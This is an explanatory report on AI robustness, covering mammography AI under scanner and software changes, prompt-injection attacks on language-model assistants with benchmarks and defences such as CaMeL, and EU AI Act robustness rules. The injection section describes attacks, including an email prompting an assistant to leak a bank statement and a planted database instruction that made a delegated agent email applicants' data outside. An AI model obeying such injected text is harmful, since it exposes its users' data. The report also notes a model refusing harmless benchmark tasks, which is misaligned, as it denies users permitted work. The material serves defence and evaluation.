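The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its margin but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

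If sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, the published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. The other 70 or so extra detections must be cancers that would not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of the women, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate is a better main outcome than sensitivity because it is harder to improve by finding harmless tumours.

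The trial provides evidence of robustness to some changes but not others. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial also ran for 20 months in routine practice, with radiologists who could overrule the AI.

Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of clinics and scanners, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show what would happen if the mix changed. The published results are broken down by age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by scanner. All the women were in the Swedish programme, which invites most of them every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A British programme with a three-year interval, other scanners and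 a different AI could reasonably find the trial encouraging, but it would still have to test its own system.

### A new scanner at the old threshold

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three scanner models. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose a single threshold of 23, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and then chose a separate threshold for each model.

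| Scanner | Women flagged at 23 | Known cancers missed at 23 | Own threshold | Women flagged at own threshold | Known cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |

(The known cancers are those that the radiologists had found at screening.)

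The AI flagged so few women on the Philips scanner because it gave nearly all Philips images low scores, including those with cancer. This would have looked good to anyone measuring only workload. Lowering the threshold recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers, and Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme might have to stop using an AI on some devices. There were few cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which probably makes the separate thresholds look better than they would in use.

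The three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did better on Philips images than on GE images, and their scores shifted in the opposite direction. With a threshold set on GE images, false positives on Philips images rose by between 63% and 442%, depending on the system. The shift depends on the combination of AI and scanner, so we can't assume that a result for one pair holds for another, or conclude that Philips scanners are bad for AI in general.

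In the British study, Google's AI flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% of those with a newer model from the same manufacturer. Suppose that the scanner explains the whole difference, and that a clinic replaces the old model and keeps its threshold. For every 10,000 women, the AI would then recommend

10,000 × (0.109 − 0.063) = 460

more recalls. Few of these can be cancers. About 173 women in 10,000 had a diagnosis within 39 months, and the AI was already flagging about 93 of them. Even if the new scanner revealed all the rest, at least 380 of the 460 women would be healthy.

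Most of them would not receive a letter, because the AI replaces only one reader and disagreements go to arbitration. The radiologists would have more work instead. In the study's workload totals, one arbitration is equivalent to five ordinary readings, so 460 additional disagreements would add the equivalent of 2,300 readings. Replacing the second reader with the AI had saved about 7,400 readings per 10,000 women, and the new scanner would undo almost a third of that saving.

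Kelly and colleagues saw something similar when they connected the AI to two London services in 2023, without letting it influence any decisions. They had set the thresholds using data from around 2016. In the first weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the old data. AUC depends only on how the AI ranks the women, so if a new scanner added ten points to every score, the AUC would not change, but many more women would cross the threshold. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, aiming for the AI's rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. One service just met this target, at 6.7% against 4.7%, but the other was still at 10% against 4.7%.

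A software update can have the same effect without a new scanner. In north-east Scotland, an AI called Mia flagged between 8% and 13% of women a month before an update to the scanners' software and between 24% and 39% afterwards, although nobody had changed the AI. The human first reader's recall rate hardly changed. By the standard of the car-recognition experiments, the update was within the range that humans tolerate, so Mia should have been robust to it. The University of Aberdeen concluded that such updates make continuous monitoring essential. Updates to the AI itself also need checking. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes an update that gave the highest score to more of the screen-detected cancers but made no difference for interval cancers.

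The women being screened can also differ from those used to set the threshold. When Schurz and colleagues set it using women aged 40 to 49 and applied it to everyone aged 40 to 74, the systems found 19% to 36% more cancers, but false positives rose by 130% to 232%. Leaving out only the women with the densest breasts did not significantly change the AUC, but the resulting threshold raised false positives by 27% to 35%.

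### Interchangeable with a radiologist

Follow-up takes years, and a developer may want an answer sooner. One option is to test whether the AI is interchangeable with a human reader, meaning that it disagrees with readers about as much as they disagree with each other. *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* does this with an individual equivalence index. In the version for an AI,

γ = E(AI − reader)² − E(reader − another reader)²,

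where E is the average over patients. The AI passes if the data show that γ is at most a limit θ, which the researchers choose in advance. For a decision such as recall, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, a squared difference is 1 when two readers disagree and 0 when they agree. The index is then the AI's rate of disagreement with readers minus the readers' rate of disagreement with each other.

Suppose two radiologists disagree with each other about 300 of 10,000 women, and an AI also disagrees with each of them about 300, so its γ is 0. A second AI makes the same decisions, except that it also flags 30 cancers that both radiologists missed. It disagrees with each of them about 330 women, so its γ is 0.003. With a limit of 0.002, the first AI would pass and the second would fail, although the second finds 30 more cancers and raises no more false alarms. Where radiologists tend to miss the same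 faint tumours, an AI can agree with them more often by missing those tumours too.

When a radiologist and an AI disagree, either may be right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultant radiologists and an AI disagreed in 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 and the consultants in 145. In disagreements with junior residents, the AI was right in 560 of 838. An agreement score falls by the same amount for each disagreement, whoever was right.

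Readers' labels are also an unstable reference. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared an AI's fixed findings in breast tissue with readers' labels under two labelling conditions. Average agreement was 54.7% in both, but almost 20% of individual pairs of a reader and a finding switched between agreement and disagreement, in nearly equal numbers each way.

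Agreement is more useful when no later event will reveal the correct answer. No biopsy can confirm a child's bone age, which doctors estimate from an X-ray of the hand, and *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used the equivalence index to compare software with three experts. Tumour outlines are similar. *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, by Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, from the US Food and Drug Administration, replaces the squared difference in the index with 1 minus the Dice coefficient. The Dice coefficient is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If experts' outlines have an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 with each other and 0.80 with the AI's, the index is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.

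The first test starts by assuming that the AI is not interchangeable, so a study with too few patients will usually fail it. The test from Hu, Sahiner and colleagues starts by assuming no difference, so a small study will often find none. They warn that this does not prove the AI and the experts are the same, but a manufacturer in a hurry might ignore the warning.

Interchangeability is also a stricter requirement than a screening programme needs. *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* distinguishes it from replacement, which requires equal performance over the whole population but not the same result for each patient. An AI that finds different cancers than a radiologist does can be a good replacement, and it may be even more useful when paired with the remaining radiologist.

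### A specification for each task

General tests of medical AI are becoming broader. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies 40 kinds of perturbation, 28 of them specific to medicine, to images from eight types of medical imaging. On questions about the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, lost 54% of its performance, while the models built for medicine lost less than 20%. These results can help a developer choose a model to start from, but a screening programme can't use them to predict how many women it will recall after replacing a scanner.

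Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that testers should start from the task. (Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses.) They propose writing a specification before testing that sets out which kinds of robustness have priority for the task. This specification connects the abstract language of regulation with concrete tests. According to the summary *Tailoring robustness tests for biomedical foundation models*, the tests should reflect realistic ways performance degrades and use the metrics critical to the task.

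The argument is persuasive for mammography, where the studies above supply much of what a specification would contain. It could name each scanner and software version in the programme, require the threshold to be rechecked whenever either changes, and require results to be reported by age and breast density. Its criteria could include the number of women flagged and the extra work for the arbitration panel, as well as sensitivity. A model that answers doctors' questions about drug doses would need an entirely different specification, even if both models were built on the same foundation model.

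The hardest part to specify is how soon anyone will notice a failure. The London services could see within two weeks that the AI was flagging too many women. But Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At the rate in their older data, that means screening about 20,000 to 26,000 women, and interval cancers take up to three years to appear. The recall rate therefore has to serve as the early warning, but it does not reveal some failures, such as an update that made the AI flag the wrong women in the usual numbers.

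## Language-model assistants that read untrusted text

Most changes that disrupt an AI in a screening programme, such as software updates, do so by accident. An assistant that reads its user's email must also handle text written to mislead it. Such an assistant, often called an agent, combines a language model with tools, programs that let it search the web, open files, send messages or make payments. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one until it has finished the user's task.

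Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email, and a message from a stranger contains a sentence asking for the user's latest bank statement. If the assistant sends the statement, the stranger's prompt injection has succeeded. In this kind of attack, a model treats text from a third party as an instruction. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AgentDojo* (2024) that language models are vulnerable because they have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text.

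Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for these attacks. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

### No original to compare with

In the image experiments, an attacker starts with a photograph and may change each pixel by at most 8/255. When an attacker writes an entire email, there is no original to measure changes against. Even for a document that has an original, the number of changed words is a poor measure of harm. Changing one digit of an account number on an invoice can send the money to a thief, while rewriting every sentence of the covering letter may do no harm.

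Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate with the move from classifiers to language models, even though a decade of work had not solved the problem of small changes to an input. In prompt injection, the attacker can write anything and spread it over several messages. Automated searches for attacks are weak because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel. People often still find better attacks than programs do, so a failed search is even weaker evidence of safety than it is for images. A realistic test also needs a working mailbox or bank to attack, and companies sometimes update the leading models without announcing it, so a result may describe a version that no longer exists.

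The attacker's goal is often easier to define for these assistants than in a jailbreak, where someone tries to make a model produce harmful content and people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful. For example, an evaluator can check whether an assistant sent a bank statement out of the user's mailbox.

One reply to Rando and colleagues is that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but think the worst case has barely improved. The figures from 2026 show a large improvement against the attacks that developers test, but provide much less evidence about the worst case.

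### What one percentage leaves out

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel agency and an account on the messaging service Slack. Its first version has 97 tasks for the user and 27 goals for the attacker. Each test pairs a task with a goal from the same setting, so the workplace, with 40 tasks and six goals, provides 240 of the 629 tests. A program checks the simulated mailbox or account to see whether the message or money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model for this check because an injection that fools the assistant might also fool the model checking it.

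They also report the share of tasks the assistant completes when there is no attack and the share it completes correctly under attack. Both are needed because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

The attack success rate depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In the 2024 tests, attacks on an assistant that used GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time on Slack. In the travel agency, attacks never got the assistant to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal details, which are unrelated actions. The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. One attack succeeded 45.8% of the time when it didn't name the user, but 23.2% when it used the wrong name.

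A defence's measured robustness also depends on how much effort the attacker makes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against AgentDojo's fixed attack text and against an attacker who could revise the text up to six times, learning only whether each version had worked. PIGuard, a program that screens incoming text for injections, stopped every fixed attack on an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, but the attack success rate rose to 28.0% when the attacker could revise the text. With DataFilter, another filter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Six revisions is little effort for someone trying to steal money from a bank account. Later attacks similarly broke image defences that had done well in their first tests.

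A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, so any filter tested on that model would have looked excellent.

### A hundred attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports an attack success rate of 1% against an attacker who adapts, and describes it as a meaningful risk. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

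1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ.

For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan measured that model's attack success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts:

| Attempts | If independent, at 1% each | If independent, at 4.7% each | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
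|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some goals are much harder to reach than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success for half of an attacker's goals and no chance for the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each goal the attacker has reached about 87% of the first half, or 43% of all goals, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts, so a developer has to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts rather than calculate it from one. On a single attempt, an attacker succeeds almost five times as often against Opus 4.5 as against an assistant with an independent 1% chance per attempt, but after 100 attempts the two rates are equal.

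The number of attempts a robustness test should allow depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants one company director's files may try 100 times, so the test should measure how often at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If the attacker instead sends one email to each of a million people, the single-attempt success rate is enough, and a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 victims.

The same model can also have very different attack success rates in different systems. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A buyer choosing an assistant that clicks through web pages would learn almost nothing about its robustness from the coding result alone.

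### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the argument also applies to attacks on assistants that read untrusted text.

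Chouldechova and colleagues examine one study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The study counted the new method as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, but the older method got only one response. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 50 responses from an older model, Llama 2, to each of a set of unaltered harmful requests. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although the two studies used different judges.

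The judge can create a difference where none exists. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two assistants both fall for 10% of attacks, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes against each. If it miscounts 2% of the failures for one assistant and 10% for the other, the measured rates are 10.8% and 18%. This can happen simply because one model phrases its refusals oddly. AgentDojo's programs mostly avoid the problem, but they detect only the kinds of damage that somebody wrote a check for.

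The attacks themselves may be poor test items. In one published set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke the developer's policy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Counting distinct weaknesses would therefore be more useful than counting successful attacks. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

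Developers' latest figures are hard to compare for these reasons. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Meta instead publishes results for its guardrail software, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat.

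The percentages are not a sound basis for ranking these products. Nothing suggests that the tests behind GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate and Opus 5's 2.0% allowed the same attacks or the same number of attempts. If the 129 scenarios with zero failures were independent trials, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and that bound would apply only to attackers like the ones in the test.

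### A fooled model in a safe system

At the system level, the assistant must take no harmful action that the user didn't ask for. If safety depends on the model alone, the component-level requirement is just as strict, because the model must recognise every malicious instruction, however it is worded. Nobody knows how to prove that a model does this, and OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

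The alternative is to build the system so that a fooled model can't do much damage. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version in which the assistant chose the tools it would need before reading any outside text, then lost access to the rest. An assistant that only has to summarise email can't send any, even if a message tricks it into trying. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It could not help when the task required the tools that the attacker wanted, which was true of 17% of the tests.

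CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague, Anna.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to Anna.
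2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools that can act.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a policy, such as sending private data to someone who has no right to see it.

If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it. Anna then gets a strange summary, but the program still sends only one email, to Anna. The quarantined model could follow every injection it read without adding an action to the plan. The designers instead need a planner that turns trusted requests into sensible programs, and an interpreter without serious bugs. They can inspect and test the interpreter like other software. In the terms of the taxiway proof, CaMeL weakens the assumption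 about the network on which the rest of the system depends. It does so without changing the model, so a company can add it to a model it cannot retrain, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

The protection covers the assistant's actions better than the content of its answers. If the user asks for a hotel recommendation and the text of one hotel's listing biases the quarantined model toward that hotel, the plan still runs as written, but the user gets bad advice. Outside text can also affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

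Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attacked tasks for each model:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack and no CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
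| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL probably reflects weak ability rather than good judgement, since it completed barely a quarter of its user's tasks and would often fail at the attacker's too. GPT-5.5, by contrast, completed most tasks and resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and they cite a large public competition in which attackers found a way past every leading model tested.

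On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when a result requires one. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it also reduced task completion the most for four of five models.

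Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. If one task in 1,000 is attacked, the average figures imply that over 100,000 tasks CaMeL would prevent about 13 successful attacks and leave 21,600 more tasks unfinished. That trade is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 1,700 times as much harm as an unfinished task. An attack that empties a bank account could plausibly do that much harm, but an attack on an assistant that can only add events to a calendar is much less likely to. The calculation is rough because it combines two benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often against the unprotected assistant. An operator could also use CaMeL only for tasks that combine untrusted text with tools for making payments or sending data.

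Designs that restrict an assistant's actions suit some requests badly, whatever the model. Ma and colleagues sorted users' tasks by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open, while the actions required by "do everything on the to-do list at this web page" depend on the page. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the tasks that left the action open, well above the rates for more precise requests. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three of the four designs in the study that restrict the assistant's actions, kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task, partly because they often allowed only reading when the request didn't name an action. This restriction blocks the attack, but it can also prevent the assistant from completing the user's to-do list.

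Other designs follow the same principle. Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information to block injections, according to PYMNTS. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a design that, when given an ideal policy for each task, allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, no matter how many times the attacker tried. In practice, somebody has to write those policies, and an overly permissive one lets the attack through.

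### Secure agents in an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that several agents, each protected by CaMeL, can form an unprotected system. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent the messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treats any request from the coordinator as coming from its user. The third agent's planner therefore read the planted text as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

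Every attack that succeeded against the protected agents in the benchmark worked this way. The team also proved that the weakness is general. If agents delegate work to one another and at least one reads untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes that users may ask for any ordinary combination of steps.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the receiving planner is never given the data. It reduced the remaining 0.2% to zero and lowered task completion in the maintenance benchmark by a further 3.2 percentage points. The design supports the guarantee more fully than the current code does, because the interpreter can fail to track untrusted data that affects a value only indirectly.

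### What a careful human assistant would do

A careful secretary summarising the post would not send out a bank statement because a letter asked for it. Unlike a limit on input changes, this human standard covers requests of any wording or length, because the secretary's decision depends on who is asking and what the employer wants. It also handles exceptions. If the employer says to follow the to-do list, the secretary follows it, but would still telephone before paying an invoice with new bank details.

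Excessive caution also fails the standard, because an assistant that refuses harmless tasks is not doing its job. Claude Fable 5 often refused such tasks in the multi-agent tests, possibly because it associated the benchmark's settings with attacks.

But people fall for such tricks too. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now compares prompt injection to the social engineering of human employees. A standard of "as good as a person" could therefore permit a fair number of thefts, and setting that number would require testing people on the same tasks, as Hu and colleagues did for recognising cars. Because staff can be deceived, employers usually limit how much one person can spend and require a second signature for large payments. These controls are closer to CaMeL than to a better-trained model.

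An assistant compares even worse with a human secretary when many people use copies of it. Suppose a letter has a 1% chance of fooling each of 1,000 secretaries, independently. About ten will fall for it, and some of the others may warn their colleagues. Now suppose 1,000 people use the same assistant, and one malicious text in 100 works on it every time. The average is again ten victims per text, but all the victims come from the one text that works on every copy. An attacker can find that text by testing on a private copy, and then send only that one. Real assistants vary more than this because their users' requests and settings differ, but Ma and colleagues' attacker already looked for single texts that would work across many different requests.

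An acceptance criterion that only requires the assistant to match one careful person is therefore too weak for a product with millions of users. The criterion should also limit how many users a single text can harm before the operator notices and stops it. One update can protect every copy of the assistant within hours, while retraining 1,000 secretaries would take months. But each update also makes the last measured attack success rate out of date, so the operator has to run the tests again.

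## Robustness under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves the detail to technical standards, most of which are unfinished. The Act covers systems as different as software that grades students and software that reads medical scans, so no single robustness metric would suit all of them. The UN's lane-keeping rules, by contrast, can specify a careful driver's braking delay in seconds because they cover one kind of vehicle doing one job.

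The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education. Most of the duties apply to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which in condensed form requires the following:

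1. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as measurement institutes.
3. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use.
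4. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
5. Systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the defences must cover poisoned training data and adversarial examples, among other attacks.

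None of the paragraphs contains a number. The word "appropriate" leaves the provider to decide which performance must hold, under which changes, and how much of it the system may lose. "As resilient as possible" is hard to take literally, because adding another camera or testing for another month would nearly always make the system slightly more resilient.

The Act also classifies robustness problems differently from most engineers. A sticker and a fog bank are both perturbations that can hide a bollard from a car's camera, but the Act covers the sticker under cybersecurity in paragraph 5 and the fog under robustness in paragraph 4. A provider therefore needs separate evidence on each.

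Paragraph 4 applies to the whole system, so a provider can improve robustness without improving the model. For example, an aircraft that stops after ten rejected camera images has a fail-safe plan in the paragraph's sense. The rule on feedback loops matters for recruitment software that learns from recruiters' choices. If recruiters see only the applicants whom the software ranked highly, it gets no data that could correct its mistakes about the others.

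Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy metrics. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness the provider tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. A hospital could reasonably expect those circumstances to include a change of scanner.

Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

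### No duties before December 2027

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The systems in the table would now come under Article 15 as follows:

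| System | Start of the Article 15 duties |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that reads mammograms, where medical-device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Vision systems in cars and aircraft | No direct duty, but the EU's vehicle and aviation rules must take the requirements into account |
| An assistant that reads its user's email | None, unless the provider intends it for a high-risk use |

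If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption makes less sense for robustness than for paperwork, because a system can get worse while its design stays the same. For example, the scanner update in Scotland roughly tripled the share of women an AI flagged without any change to the AI.

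### Standards behind schedule

The European Union gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the postponement. A harmonised standard is a European standard requested by the Commission and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to follow one, but if they do, authorities presume that their systems meet the requirements it covers.

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on providers' quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, so it doesn't set a limit on, for example, how much accuracy a model may lose in fog.

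The robustness standard is at an early stage. In May 2025, the plan was a single document on accuracy and robustness, according to an entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute. On 4 August 2026, DIN began separate projects for robustness (prEN 18229-5) and accuracy (prEN 18229-4). The drafters may not have to start from scratch, but the first deadline is only 16 months after that date. The cybersecurity standard is further ahead. CEN and CENELEC submitted a draft for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027. Providers may therefore have an agreed way to handle attacks such as the sticker well before they have one for conditions such as the fog.

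In the meantime, providers can get some help from the ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards, which covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which CEN-CENELEC adopted in Europe as a technical report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, including proofs like the certificates for image classifiers. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is still a draft. None of the three parts is a harmonised standard under the Act, so following the series gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

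### What the draft of Part 3 requires

The ISO (2025) draft defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do, but its procedure is more realistic. A developer describes the domain in which the system will work, lists the perturbations it is likely to meet, chooses metrics and thresholds, and justifies them in writing. Testers then measure the effect of each perturbation separately where they can, and also test meaningful combinations.

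The draft offers five kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | How the tester uses the result |
|---|---|
| Drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions | Robust if the drop is below a threshold |
| Share of targeted tests that the system fails, such as swapping letters to imitate typing errors | Robust if the share is below a threshold |
| Probability that a random change breaks the requirement | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
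| Estimated smallest change that alters a decision | Only to compare models |
| Curvature of the model's outputs | Only to compare models |

The developer must set each threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. ISO gives no values, which is understandable in a document that covers both heart monitors and speech recognition, but this leaves the hardest decision to the company whose product is being assessed.

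The timing rule is also weak because a developer who sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, taking the system's baseline performance into account. If an early test showed that a detector loses eight percentage points in fog, the developer could choose a limit of ten, write a justification and pass the formal assessment. A stricter rule would require the developer to base the limit on the harm that missed objects cause, and to set it before anyone tests the detector.

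Other parts of the draft deal well with problems that a single test score does not reveal. Once a system is in use, developers must regularly collect representative data and test the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If they convert a network to run on different hardware, they should check that it is still robust. The draft also distinguishes independent inputs from sequences in which each output affects the next input, as when steering an aircraft along a taxiway, and warns that sampling can miss rare sequences that end in failure.

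### General standards or specific ones

In 2025, before this draft appeared, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that Part 3 could give providers the detail they need. They argue that general standards leave providers too much to interpret, which invites arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. In their analysis, the perturbations that matter, the right test and the right threshold all depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

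They illustrate this with two published studies of medical image classifiers. One classifier detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in China and tested it on images from the United States. Both teams compared a similar accuracy measure before and after the change in images, but their tests were otherwise almost entirely different.

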